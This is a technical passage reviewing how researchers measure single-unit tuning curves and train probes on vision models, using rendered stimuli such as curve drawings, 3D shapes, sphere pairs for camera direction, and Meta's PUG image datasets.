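Cammarata and colleagues more thoroughly tested the idea that ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 detect curves. If they do, each neuron's response should peak at one orientation, and together the peaks should cover the full circle of orientations. The researchers found this when they rotated natural images. Each neuron had a bell-shaped peak, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose.

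They then drew curves, varying orientation and radius together. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, so in this case simple stimuli reached the top of the range. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and even partly to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations.

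This last result suggests that the neurons may respond to any shape whose parts have the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles, each made of two straight lines, and varied them in the same way. The neurons responded when either arm of the angle lay along the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. When the researchers gradually turned the angle into an arc, the peak response rose with each step. An oriented line is therefore enough for some response, but a smooth arc produces a stronger one. The researchers also varied the colour of the curves and whether they were filled in, and confirmed that these changes had little effect on the neurons' responses.

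Drawn curves are sometimes not enough to identify what a unit detects, as with unit 4a:406 in the next layer. Its tuning curve matches that of a detector for upward-facing curves, except for unexplained responses at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, and Cammarata and colleagues conclude that "tilted 3D circle" describes it better. A rendered cup would test this description directly. As the camera rises from table height to directly above the cup, the rim changes from a line to an ellipse to a full circle. If the description is right, the response should peak at intermediate heights and change little with the cup's colour.

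Tuning curves can also serve as a standard for comparison. *Curve Circuits* (2021) set the weights of artificial curve neurons by hand and measured their responses to the same kind of drawings. The responses were close to those of the learned neurons across a range of radii and orientations.

### Directions from sparse autoencoders

The peaks of the ten neurons left some orientations uncovered, with two large gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing detectors among directions instead of neurons. The idea is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this by rewriting a layer's activations x as

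x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction and the coefficient fᵢ(x) is that direction's response to the image.

Gorton trained the autoencoders on activations from photographs and then measured the new features' responses to drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others peaked at orientations where no neuron did, filling several of the gaps. The drawings put neurons and features on the same orientation axis. With photographs alone, it would have been hard to show that a feature's preferred orientation fell between those of two neurons.

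One neuron in the layer responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on the total size of the feature activations. The third feature's maximum activation fell, and those of the other two rose. An autoencoder feature's tuning curve therefore depends on the autoencoder's settings as well as on the vision model, so a careful report would give curves for several settings. Gorton presents the results as examples and doesn't estimate how many features behave this well.

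Measurements of this kind seem to be rare, and Gorton's used drawings instead of rendered scenes. More recent work studies newer models and larger sets of features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists testability in controlled experiments among the requirements for explaining a vision model. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rewrites each image patch's 768 activations as 8,192 features. Aircraft are rigid and easy to render, so a feature that seems to stand for, say, a tail fin would be a good candidate for a pose curve. But the feature has a separate value for every patch, and turning the aircraft moves the fin from one patch to another. The experimenter would have to take the maximum or average over patches to keep the curve from mixing the fin's angle with its position.

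### Solid shapes and flat outlines

The AlexNet experiment used only flat shapes, so it could not show whether a unit that responds to a dog's head needs a solid head or only its outline. *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision* (Srinath, Emonds and colleagues, 2021) studied this difference in V4 neurons of awake monkeys.

There are far too many solid shapes to test them all, so the researchers let each neuron's responses guide the choice. They began with 80 random branching shapes, rendered with a matte or polished surface. The shapes that excited the neuron most had the best chance of producing altered versions for the next round. In each round they also rendered some of the most exciting shapes in four ways: solid and matte, solid and polished, flat and bright, and flat and dark. They then calculated a preference for solid shape:

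SP = (S − P) / max(S, P)

S is the neuron's total response to the solid versions, using whichever surface excited it more overall, and P is its total response to the flat versions, chosen the same way. The score is 1 for a neuron that responds only to solid shapes, 0 for one that responds equally to both and −1 for one that responds only to flat shapes. The first example neuron scored 0.568, so its response to solid shapes was a little over twice its response to flat ones. Of 143 neurons, 94 scored above zero.

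Srinath and colleagues give two reasons to think their procedure didn't bias the results toward solid shapes, even though those were the shapes it selected and altered. First, most neurons ranked the solid and flat versions of the shapes in much the same order, so a search among solid shapes should also find good flat ones. Second, a fixed set of matched shapes, which they used in a separate imaging experiment, gave essentially the same distribution of preferences. A substantial minority of neurons responded more to flat shapes, so the procedure evidently didn't prevent that preference from appearing.

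They found a similar distribution of preferences for flat and solid shape in AlexNet's third layer. Since the most responsive solid and flat shapes tend to have the same outlines, testing a unit in the middle of a network with silhouettes could reveal the right preferred outline but miss a large part of the response. The score alone can't describe a unit's tuning either, because it combines all the shapes into one number, and two units with the same score may respond to completely different solids.

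### Left and right profiles

"Left" may be the most doubtful part of the label "left-facing dog head", because a unit could respond similarly to heads facing either way. In one face-selective region of the macaque brain, neurons respond differently to profile and frontal views but similarly to left and right profiles. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in artificial networks in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*. They rendered 225 objects, 25 from each of nine categories, at nine angles from −90° to +90°.

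Their main measure applies to a whole layer. For each object, they calculated how much the layer's activation patterns differed between every pair of views. They then replaced one view in each pair with its mirror view and correlated the new differences with the original ones. A high correlation means that the layer distinguishes between angles but treats mirror views alike. A layer in which half the units preferred the left profile and half the right would not score highly, because the two profiles would produce different patterns. But the measure doesn't give the number of mirror-symmetric units, and a layer with a high score could still contain a few units that prefer the left profile.

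In AlexNet, faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals scored below 0.1 in every convolutional layer and above 0.6 from fc6 onwards. This is consistent with Aubry and Russell's plots, in which the left-facing and right-facing views of cars and chairs largely coincided at fc6. Cars and boats had high scores even in the first layer, since their front and back halves also look alike. Fruits and flowers had low scores in all layers.

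Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the jump in two steps. Training on symmetrical objects makes the last convolutional layers respond to a flipped image with a flipped map of activations. The next layer combines activations from all positions, which largely removes the difference between a map and its mirror image. To test the role of training, they trained a network on photographs of house numbers, most of which are asymmetrical digits, and its score for faces was very low. They then flipped half the images and trained two more networks on the resulting set. The score was high when flipped digits kept their labels, so that a mirrored 7 still counted as a 7, and low when they counted as ten new categories. Because these two networks saw the same images, the difference came from the task.

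For each object, they also picked an fc6 unit whose response changed strongly with the angle but was similar for mirror views. The unit's tuning curve kept its shape when they greyed out everything except the image regions that most affected its response, but lost it when they greyed out those regions instead. Scrambling the positions of the important regions made little difference. For example, a unit with equal peaks for the two profiles of a car may be responding to wheels wherever they are, not to the car as a whole.

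A unit in a late layer of a convolutional classifier is therefore more likely to have two equal peaks than one. An experimenter who rendered only angles from −90° to 0° would miss the second peak and wrongly confirm the description "left-facing". The pattern also appeared in six other convolutional models but not in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

### Scores for selectivity and invariance

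A network has thousands of units, so researchers often reduce each curve to a score. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, did this for networks trained to identify both an object's category and its viewpoint. One of their datasets, Biased-Cars, has 15,000 rendered street scenes with five car models, and they divided the cars' angles into five ranges of 18°. Colour, lighting, background and clutter also vary. For each unit, they averaged the activations for every combination of car model and angle range, then rescaled the 25 averages to between 0 and 1.

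The selectivity for category compares the car that excites the unit most with the others:

S = (p − q) / (p + q)

where p is the average response to the preferred car over all angles and q is the average response to the other cars. The invariance to viewpoint is

I = 1 − (highest − lowest response to the preferred car across angles)

They calculate the selectivity for viewpoint and the invariance to category in the same way, with the two factors exchanged. A unit counts as a category unit if its selectivity for category is the higher of the two, and otherwise as a viewpoint unit. Its specialization score is the square root of its selectivity for that factor times its invariance to the other. Four invented units show how this works. All of them respond only to the Ford Thunderbird, one of the five cars:

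| Response to the Thunderbird at the five angles | Selectivity for category | Invariance to viewpoint | Specialization |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0.875, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The invariance score uses only the highest and lowest values, so the last two units have the same scores even though one responds to the car from almost every angle and the other from only one. A specialization of zero doesn't mean that a unit is hard to describe. The last unit has a clear description, "Thunderbird from this angle", and a unit for left-facing dog heads would resemble it.

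Madan and colleagues used the score to study why some networks recognise a car from an angle at which it never appeared in training. When they increased the number of car-and-angle combinations while keeping the number of training images fixed, accuracy on unseen combinations rose, and so did the median specialization of units in the last convolutional layer. Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, had more specialised units than a single network trained on both tasks and did much better on unseen combinations. Doubling the width of the single network didn't close the gap, so the advantage doesn't come from having more units.

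The accuracy results also held for photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. The evidence that specialization causes the better accuracy is weaker, because the two rise together across networks and more varied training could cause both. The cars are shown only from 0° to 90°, so a viewpoint unit in this study may respond equally to the mirror view, as many units did in Farzmahdi and colleagues' experiments.

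### A stimulus optimised in 3D

In all these experiments, researchers had to supply the shapes, or at least the parts to build them from. Elumalai and colleagues instead start with a flat sheet or a sphere and deform it until its rendered image strongly excites the unit. They then measure tuning curves using the resulting shape. Each unit is a network's prediction of one V4 neuron's response.

The deformation uses a set of control points on the surface. Each corner v of the mesh M moves by

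Δv = Σ_k δ_k exp(−‖v − c_k‖² / 2σ_k²)

where c_k is the position of a control point, δ_k is the direction and distance it pulls, and σ_k is how far its pull extends. The search adjusts δ_k and σ_k, so neighbouring corners tend to move together. It minimises

L = −f(R(M)) + λ_lap L_lap + λ_edge L_edge + λ_area L_area + λ_arap L_arap

The first term is the unit's response to the rendered image with its sign reversed, so minimising it makes the response as large as possible. Without the other four terms, the search could stretch, fold or collapse the mesh. Each is an average over the mesh:

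| Term | Quantity averaged | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L_lap | Squared distance from a corner to the mean position of its neighbours | Keeps the surface smooth |
| L_edge | Squared difference between an edge's length and the mean length | Prevents stretching and shearing |
| L_area | Squared difference between a triangle's area and the mean area | Prevents thin or collapsed triangles |
| L_arap | Squared part of an edge that is perpendicular to its original direction | Keeps edges pointing roughly as they did at the start |

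The researchers chose the four weights λ by trying a grid of values. The resulting shape is a compromise between exciting the unit and keeping the mesh regular.

The search was tested on two simulated cells whose best images are known. The simple cell responds best to a Gabor pattern, a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges. The complex cell responds to the same pattern wherever the stripes fall within the patch. In both cases the search produced a surface whose shading formed the right stripes, and the response approached its maximum of 1. For the complex cell, different random starts gave stripes in different positions, as expected for a cell that is invariant to position. The search can therefore find the best image in two easy cases, but this is weaker evidence that it can do so for V4 neurons, whose best images may need colours or textures that a grey surface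 cannot produce.

Elumalai and colleagues then took one optimised shape, for a unit they call 521, and measured the unit's responses as they changed the shape's pose and lighting. When they varied azimuth and elevation together, the unit tolerated moderate rotations from the original view. When they varied the lighting, it responded most with the lamp near the front, especially toward the upper right. The shape's curved form was visible under nearly all the lamp positions, but only some patterns of shading excited the unit. "Curved surface" is therefore too broad a description, and something like "curved surface lit from near the front" fits better, at least for this shape.

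The study has several limits, most of which the researchers state. They hand-picked units whose pixel-optimised images already looked like geometric shapes, so the results do not show how common such tuning is in V4. They did not optimise texture or colour. The 3D shapes also excited the units less than the pixel-optimised images did, which the researchers attribute to the missing texture. The four regularising terms and the fixed lighting may also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

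The largest limitation is that no animal saw the shapes. If the network predicts the neuron badly for grey, untextured objects, the curves describe only the network. Recordings from V4 neurons make the result for light direction somewhat plausible. Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, showed monkeys eight 3D shapes lit from four directions. The neurons were broadly selective for both shape and light direction, without a preference for a unique direction. A V4 neuron that responds to light direction would therefore not be unusual, but testing whether the neuron modeled by unit 521 prefers light from the upper right would require recording from that neuron.

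### The same unit with another object

The light curve of unit 521 also depends on how the search produced the object. The lamp stayed in one place, near the camera, while the search shaped the surface to excite the unit under that light. Moving the lamp away from the front is therefore likely to lower the response even if the unit has no general preference for frontal light. The preference for the upper right is better evidence of the unit's own tuning, if the original lamp wasn't off-centre in the same direction. Repeating the search with the lamp on the left would be a simple control. If the new curve peaked on the left, the peak would mostly reflect the shape, whereas a peak still near the front would mostly reflect the unit.

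Ready-made objects cause a similar problem. Suppose the dog-head unit responds to a long muzzle pointing left. The azimuth curve of a collie would have a clear peak at −90°, while that of a pug, whose muzzle is very short, would be almost flat. An experimenter who used the collie would report a unit that responds to left-facing dog heads, and one who used the pug would report a unit that doesn't respond to dogs, though both had measured correctly. The baseline can also flatten the curve, even for the collie, if strong light from behind hides the muzzle in shadow. Such dependence is common in practice, since combinations of style and viewpoint accounted for about a third of the variance even in the last layer that Aubry and Russell studied.

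Experimenters should therefore report the object and baseline values behind each tuning curve. To support a unit name that covers all dogs, they need curves for many breeds under several lighting conditions, and should show them separately as well as averaged. An average over ten collies and ten pugs would have a peak at −90° about half as high as the peak for collies alone, which describes neither breed.

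## Reading camera direction from frozen models

A vision model can encode the direction of the camera without having a single unit for it. The information may lie in small changes across thousands of units, none of which has a tuning curve that stands out. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a scene factor from a layer's activations. The vision model stays frozen, meaning that its own weights do not change. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations:

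prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations, and the experimenter fits the weights w and the constant b by regression on labelled images. Rendered images suit this well because the scene description already contains the exact label.

### How an accurate probe can mislead

A very flexible probe could compute the camera direction itself from raw information about edges and brightness, so its success would reveal little about the vision model. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (Shkolnikov, 2026) cites Hewitt and Liang for this concern and restricts even linear probes to a few dimensions.

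Even a simple probe can read camera direction accurately from a model that has no general code for it. Experimenters usually train and test a probe on the same range of camera positions. Within that range, a few image measurements, such as how large each object looks and where its shadow falls, can be enough to calculate the direction, so a probe can succeed if the layer contains only those measurements. The preprint *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) tests for a more general code by evaluating probes at camera positions unlike those used to train them.

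### Two objects at fixed pixels

Ding's main scenes each contain a red and a blue sphere of equal size on a checkered floor, lit by a fixed lamp. The renderer adjusts the focal length and orientation of every camera so that the spheres' centres always fall on the same two pixels. Otherwise, a probe could read the camera direction from the spheres' positions in the image. The spheres' apparent sizes, the shading, the shadows and the floor still change as the camera moves.

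The label α is the horizontal angle between the camera's optical axis and the line perpendicular to the pair. It is 0° when the camera faces the pair squarely from one side and 180° when it does so from the other. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Ding renders 48 scenes with different sphere sizes and separations, and uses 33 for training, 7 for validation and 8 for testing.
2. In each scene the camera follows six circles that pass through both objects and four ellipses centred between them. With 14 views per path, this makes 6,720 images.
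3. Eight frozen models process the images. At each layer, Ding averages the activations over a small square inside each sphere, which gives one list of numbers, a, for the red sphere and another, b, for the blue one.
4. A linear probe learns to predict cos α and sin α from a and b, using only the circles in the training scenes. Predicting these two numbers instead of the angle avoids a jump between 359° and 0°. The validation scenes determine which layer to use.
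5. Ding tests the probe on the ellipses in the test scenes and groups the views by their distance to the nearest training camera, in units of the separation between the spheres. Views closer than 0.25 are within coverage (200 views), and those at 0.5 or more are outside it (203 views).

The shapes of the paths explain why so many views are outside coverage. When the spheres are 3 units apart, the circles extend up to 10.8 units from the pair on one side but at most 0.7 units on the other. The ellipses stay at least 2.5 units from the midpoint. The probe is therefore tested on distant cameras on a side where it was trained only on very close ones.

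For comparison, Ding trains decoders only on measurements of the image, without the models' activations. The measurements are the position and area of each sphere's outline, and the area, offset and spread of each shadow. The best of these decoders is a small neural network.

### Accuracy beyond the training cameras

The table gives the mean error in degrees on the test ellipses; guessing would give 90°. The last column shows the share of variance explained by a plane common to all scenes.

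| Model | Training | Within coverage | Outside coverage | Shared plane |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PixArt-α | Image generation | 4.5 | 6.5 | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Image generation | 6.5 | 22.3 | 87% |
| DiT-XL/2 | Image generation | 4.4 | 8.3 | 68% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Image generation | 2.1 | 7.7 | 52% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 2.6 | 6.8 | 69% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 2.1 | 6.2 | 53% |
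| CLIP | Images and captions | 2.6 | 8.0 | 54% |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 3.0 | 7.5 | 41% |
| Measured geometry, neural network | – | 2.4 | 63.4 | – |

Within coverage, the decoder of measured geometry is as accurate as the probes, so testing only there would not distinguish them. Outside coverage, its error rises to 63°, while the probes of seven models stay between 6° and 8° and that of Stable Diffusion 3 reaches 22°. The exact values are uncertain because there are only eight test scenes, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The 95% interval is 46° to 78° for the geometry decoder and 6° to 7° for PixArt-α.

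A linear decoder of the spheres' outlines does even worse, with an error of 102°, so its predictions tend to point the wrong way. The training paths may be responsible, because a distant camera on them is always on the same side of the pair. Any measurement that reflects distance is therefore also a clue to the side, but that clue is wrong outside coverage.

The models don't always outperform the measurements on new camera paths. When Ding trained on small circles and tested on large ones, the geometry decoder had an error of 5.6° and the PixArt-α probe 8.4°. Whether the measurements fail depends on what the training paths leave out.

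The control also covers only the cues that Ding measured. It leaves out the shading on the spheres and the perspective of the floor, and a model could have learned to use either. A linear probe on the models' input, before any processing, had errors of 73° to 98° outside coverage, so the models must at least transform these cues. The results are good evidence that the probes use more than object size and shadows, but weaker evidence that the models represent a geometric angle. The views are new to the probe, but the models may have seen similar ones in training.

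### A plane shared by all scenes

A probe can recover α however the model stores it. Ding also tested a more specific form of storage by reversing the prediction, from the angle to the activations. The quantity to predict is the difference between the two objects' activations, h = a − b, after subtracting its mean over the camera path:

h(α) ≈ w₁ cos α + w₂ sin α

The weight lists w₁ and w₂ together form the map W, which is the same for every scene. As the camera goes round, the predicted difference traces an ellipse in the plane that w₁ and w₂ span.

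For a single unit, the sum of a cosine and a sine is a shifted cosine, so the unit's part of h is A cos(α − φ), a broad tuning curve with one peak at φ and height A. One such curve is ambiguous, because directions equally far to the left and right of the peak give the same value. Two units with different peaks are enough to resolve this in principle, and averaging over many makes the result less sensitive to noise. The plane can therefore be used to identify a variable that no single tuning curve would identify. It would not capture some other units at all, such as one that responded equally to opposite directions, because that unit would follow cos 2α, which adds nothing to the plane.

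In PixArt-α, the plane explains 71% of the variance in the test scenes at block 6 (the seventh of 28, since Ding numbers them from 0). It explains 30% at the input and 42% at block 5, so most of the increase happens between blocks 5 and 6. Shuffling the angle labels reduces the explained variance to zero. PixArt-α generates images by removing noise, so Ding has to add noise to each render before the model can process it. The main result uses the same noise for all views of a scene. With different noise for each view, the plane explains 34%.

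Ding calls the plane relational because a plane fitted to either object's activations alone explains only 5%. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint's figure of 47% for the two objects' activations side by side. The regression fits each activation separately, so the side-by-side score should be a weighted average of the two objects' scores, and it can't be 47% if both are 5%. The 5% may come from a different calculation, such as a single map applied to both objects. It is safer to compare 71% for the difference with 47% for the two side by side, which still favours the difference, but by much less.

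A model with a strong plane can still yield a probe that extrapolates poorly. Stable Diffusion 3 has the strongest plane but the worst error outside coverage, while MAE has a weaker plane and the lowest error.

### Other shapes and scanned objects

Ding then rendered the same camera positions again, first changing one property at a time, and finally varying all of them or using real objects. The errors below are in degrees and are all for views outside coverage.

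| Scenes | PixArt-α | DINOv2 | Measured geometry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spheres | 6.5 | 6.8 | 63.4 |
| Light varies | 8.1 | 6.9 | 67.5 |
| Colours vary | 11.8 | 6.0 | 63.4 |
| Floor varies | 39.8 | 16.7 | 63.4 |
| Cylinders | 67.8 | 54.6 | 86.5 |
| Cubes aligned with the pair | 34.3 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Cubes aligned with the world | 9.8 | 31.7 | 79.1 |
| Shape, colour, floor and light vary | 58.5 | 34.3 | 76.5 |
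| Scanned objects | 94.4 | 47.5 | 42.2 |

Both probes have an error of 3° or less for cylinders within coverage, but their success with spheres outside coverage does not extend to cylinders. Ding attributes this to the visible top of a cylinder, which changes with the height of the camera as well as its direction. Every view outside coverage also has a camera elevation that was absent from the probe's training views near that direction, so the experiment can't show whether the new direction or the new elevation causes the failure. Spheres avoid this problem because they have no top or faces, which makes them unusually favourable objects for the test.

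The plane is more stable than the probes. When the light, colours or floor vary, a plane fitted to the original spheres explains almost as much of PixArt-α's variance as a newly fitted one. For cylinders and cubes, it explains about 20%, compared with about 34% for planes fitted to those shapes.

Each scanned scene contains two household objects, with realistic lighting and a textured floor. No model has a single plane that fits all these scenes well. The best one, in Stable Diffusion 1.5, explains 14% of the variance. In PixArt-α, each pair of objects has its own plane, which explains about a quarter of the variance on a camera circle left out of the fit. This is a weak finding, as Ding points out, because any activation that varies smoothly around a circle will contain some cosine and sine.

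Some models still do well on the scanned objects without a shared plane. The probe of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an error of about 7° within coverage and 14° outside it, and MAE's error outside coverage is about 20°. The geometry decoder already has an error of 49° within coverage, so it no longer works as a control, as it did for spheres. Averaging over a larger area of each object reduces DINOv2's error outside coverage from 48° to 28°, so some of the failures depend on how the experimenter collects the activations.

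### Editing the plane

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether PixArt-α uses the plane, Ding removed it at block 6 by setting the activations' coordinates in it to their average. A probe's error one block later rose from 7° to 37°. Removing six other directions with slightly more variance raised the error only to 9°, so the effect comes from the plane and not from the amount of variance removed. By the last block the error had fallen to 13°, compared with 7° without the edit, so some information about direction reaches the later blocks by another route.

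Rotating the plane's coordinates by 180° did not make the later blocks represent the opposite direction. The decoded angle was at first about 90° from both the original and opposite directions, then moved back towards the original.

The plane carries information about the camera but does not control it, as Ding found in two attempts to turn the camera in generated images. In the first, Ding held the plane at a new direction while PixArt-α regenerated a render from noise. In the eight cases where the model could reproduce the original faithfully, Ding requested turns of 90° and 180°, but the view never moved by more than about 7°. The spheres' material, the shadows and the floor texture changed instead. In the second attempt, Ding adjusted the image during generation to bring a probe's output to the desired direction. The output came within 10° of the target, but the spheres only changed colour.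 The probe uses activations from the spheres, which cover 5% of the model's compressed image, whereas the perspective of the scene is spread over the floor and background.

Probes can still help engineers control a camera. In *AC3D*, Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on all 32 blocks of a video generator and found that camera pose was easiest to read in blocks 13 to 21. They concluded that the model builds on the camera information from there, and fed their own camera settings into only the first eight blocks. This improved visual quality by about 10%. Unlike Ding, who overwrote a few activations in an unchanged model, they trained new components to supply those settings across the whole image.

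### Other probes of 3D knowledge

Ding's work follows a line of studies that mostly use photographs. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, trained probes to predict the depth and surface orientation of every pixel. DINOv2 did best of the models they tested, and CLIP was among the worst. CLIP's depth maps seemed to reflect rough rules such as "floor pixels are close", the kind of shortcut Ding's coverage test is meant to expose. El Banani and colleagues used nonlinear probes because they saw no reason why a model should store 3D properties in linear form. Nonlinear probes can find more, but they make it harder to tell how much of the result comes from the probe rather than the model.

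They also matched points between two views of the same object by comparing activations directly, without training a probe. All models got worse as the angle between the views grew. This is consistent with Ding's results, because an activation that changes with the camera helps with decoding direction but hinders matching. CLIP's good result in Ding's test is also consistent with its poor result on depth, because the two tests measure different properties.

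Later studies changed what the probe predicts. *ImageNet3D* (2024) uses three linear classifiers, one for each parameter of an object's viewpoint. *Feat2GS* (2024) measures how well a model's activations help to render a scene from a new viewpoint, so it needs no 3D labels.

*The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) came closest to Ding's control. The researchers reconstructed 3D scenes from videos, added a green camera and a red ball, and rendered images for two tasks: judging which of the two objects is closer, and judging whether the green camera has a clear view of the ball. Linear probes of some networks matched people on the first task. On the second, the best network scored 54%, compared with 87% for people and 50% for chance. After retraining on the second task, four networks reached human accuracy. The researchers then moved the camera and ball gradually past an obstacle,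 and the best network fell to 66%, while three human participants averaged 87%. They concluded that the networks had relied on the size and position of the objects instead of the line of sight. As in Ding's experiment, the shortcut was revealed only by test images in which those cues no longer predicted the answer.

A different control measures how well the probe does without the video model's activations. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small transformer as a probe to recover 3D points from the activations of video models. As a lower reference, they gave the probe DINOv2 activations from each frame separately, so it had to combine the frames itself. As an upper reference, they used Fast3R, a model trained for 3D reconstruction. On large scenes, the error was 2.81 for DINOv2, 1.38 for Fast3R and 1.05 for the video generator WAN2.1-14B.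 The ground truth came from another reconstruction model, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model.

Shkolnikov's study of fourteen models gives further evidence that such information is spread out. Linear probes estimated the joint angles of hands in photographs with an error of 6.1°. In DINOv2, the 16 attention heads (parallel parts of a layer) each carried a similar amount of the information, and none specialised in one joint. Five models reached nearly equal accuracy although their activations differed considerably, so equal probe scores do not mean that two models store a variable in the same way. For head pose, Shkolnikov tested the probes on people absent from the training images but not on a held-out range of head angles. A probe could therefore rely on image measurements that work only within the range of angles used in training.

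## Meta's PUG datasets

In 2023 Meta's research lab FAIR released Photorealistic Unreal Graphics (PUG), four large sets of rendered images for others to reuse. Most of the researchers described so far rendered images for a single study. FAIR used the PUG images to measure accuracy and compare embeddings. The images can also be used to study the tuning of single units, which the lab didn't do.

### From game assets to images

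To build an environment, the *PUG* researchers collected 3D objects and backgrounds from the Epic Games store and from Sketchfab, a website where people share 3D models. They imported these into the Unreal editor and added scripts that let outside commands change the scene. They then compiled everything into a Linux program that runs on a standard cluster of graphics processors.

A user writes the scene settings, such as the object, the background and the camera angle, in JSON, a plain text format for names and values. A Python library called TorchMultiverse sends them over a network connection to the running program. When the scene is ready, the user sends a command to freeze it and gets an image back. Each image took about a second to render on an Nvidia V100, so the researchers could render some 200,000 images in about an hour on 64 processors.

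An experimenter could in principle use such a program to measure a coarse tuning curve and then request more images around its peak, but this is hard with PUG. Gutbier's bachelor's thesis, *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin* (2025), reports that the released Python code is incomplete and doesn't work, and that Meta hasn't published the Unreal side. Most users therefore have to work with the finished images and the factor values that Meta chose. Each set includes a table of every image's factor values. The licence forbids commercial use and the training of generative models.

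### Every combination for 70 animals

PUG: Animals is the full factorial set mentioned earlier, with 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles. The textures are the animal's own surface, sky, grass and asphalt, and the backgrounds range from a restaurant to the ocean floor. The same 3D elephant appears against all 64 backgrounds. The researchers argue that if a network recognises it on a road but not in a museum, the background must be the cause.

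This holds if "background" includes lighting, which PUG: Animals doesn't vary separately. Two of the backgrounds show Tokyo by day and by night, so a unit that responds differently to them may just be responding to brightness.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional classifier, on part of the grid and tested it on the rest. After training on 50 backgrounds, it recognised animals on the other 14 with 80% accuracy. Its accuracy was much lower after training on only 30 backgrounds.

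They then added training images of some animals on every background, so that no background in the test was new. Surprisingly, this lowered the accuracy for the remaining animals. A plausible reason is that the additional backgrounds appeared in training only with those few animals, so the network learned to treat the backgrounds as evidence for them. In contrast, showing at least 10 animals in every texture improved accuracy for the others. Adding textures probably helped more than adding backgrounds because the network had otherwise been trained on only one texture, but on dozens of backgrounds.

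### How a change of scene moves an embedding

The complete grid also allows a test of whether a model represents the same change in the same way for different objects. The researchers call this property equivariance. Let z be the embedding of an image, scaled to length 1. For animal i, the effect of replacing background k with background l is the difference

v_i = z(animal i, background l) − z(animal i, background k)

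The measure is the cosine of the angle between the differences for two animals:

s = (v_i · v_j) / (‖v_i‖ ‖v_j‖)

The cosine is 1 if both embeddings move in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. The researchers average it over pairs of animals and all possible changes of the factor. Suppose moving from a village square to a restaurant changes a penguin's embedding by (2, 1, 0) and a cat's by (2, 0, 1). The cosine is then 4/5, or 0.8. The shared part of the change, (2, 0, 0), has a squared length of 4, and each animal's own part adds 1, for a total of 5. If all the changes are about equally long and the animals' own parts are unrelated, the cosine is therefore the share of the squared length that comes from the change all animals have in common.

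The researchers applied the measure to nine models that match images with text, including several versions of CLIP. They also wrote a caption for each image, such as "a photo of a big penguin textured with grass on a village square background", and calculated the same cosine for the caption embeddings. Finally, they compared the change in each image's embedding with the change in its own caption's embedding. The averages over the nine models were:

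| Factor that changes | Between images | Between captions | Image against its caption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Background | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Texture | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Size | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Changing the background moves the embeddings of different animals in nearly the same direction. Changing the size moves each animal's embedding in a different direction, and changing the camera angle also produces little or no common direction.

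Part of the difference between background and texture may already be in the pixels. If a penguin and a cat both move from the square to the restaurant, the pixels around them change in almost exactly the same way. If both get a grass texture, the changed pixels form the shape of a penguin in one image and a cat in the other. Calculating the cosine for the raw pixels, or for a network with random weights, would show how much of the 0.78 comes from training.

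The cosine also doesn't measure how far the embedding moves. A value of 0.06 for size could come from a model that responds strongly to size but differently for each animal, or equally from a model that hardly responds to size, so that small irregularities determine the direction. Reporting the average length of the changes alongside the cosine would distinguish these cases.

The high values for captions also need some caution, because all captions follow one template and the same words change in the same place. The researchers add that embeddings of length 1 lie on a sphere, where parallel lines are a poor model except between nearby points. The template keeps the captions close together, so the measure may suit captions better than images.

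### ImageNet classes, one change at a time

PUG: ImageNet lets researchers test existing classifiers without retraining them. It contains 724 objects from 151 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and varies one factor at a time. Each object has 122 images, covering 64 backgrounds, 18 camera orientations, 18 object orientations, 6 sizes, 9 textures and 7 lights, for a total of 88,328 images. Showing every combination of these values would require almost eight million images per object.

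The table shows the percentage of images that four of the models classified correctly. ViT-Base and Swin are transformers, ResNet-101 is a convolutional network, and this version of CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis, pitch is tilting up or down, and roll is rotation in the plane of the picture.

| | ViT-Base | Swin | ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
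|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet photographs | 84.3 | 83.6 | 82.3 | 72.8 |
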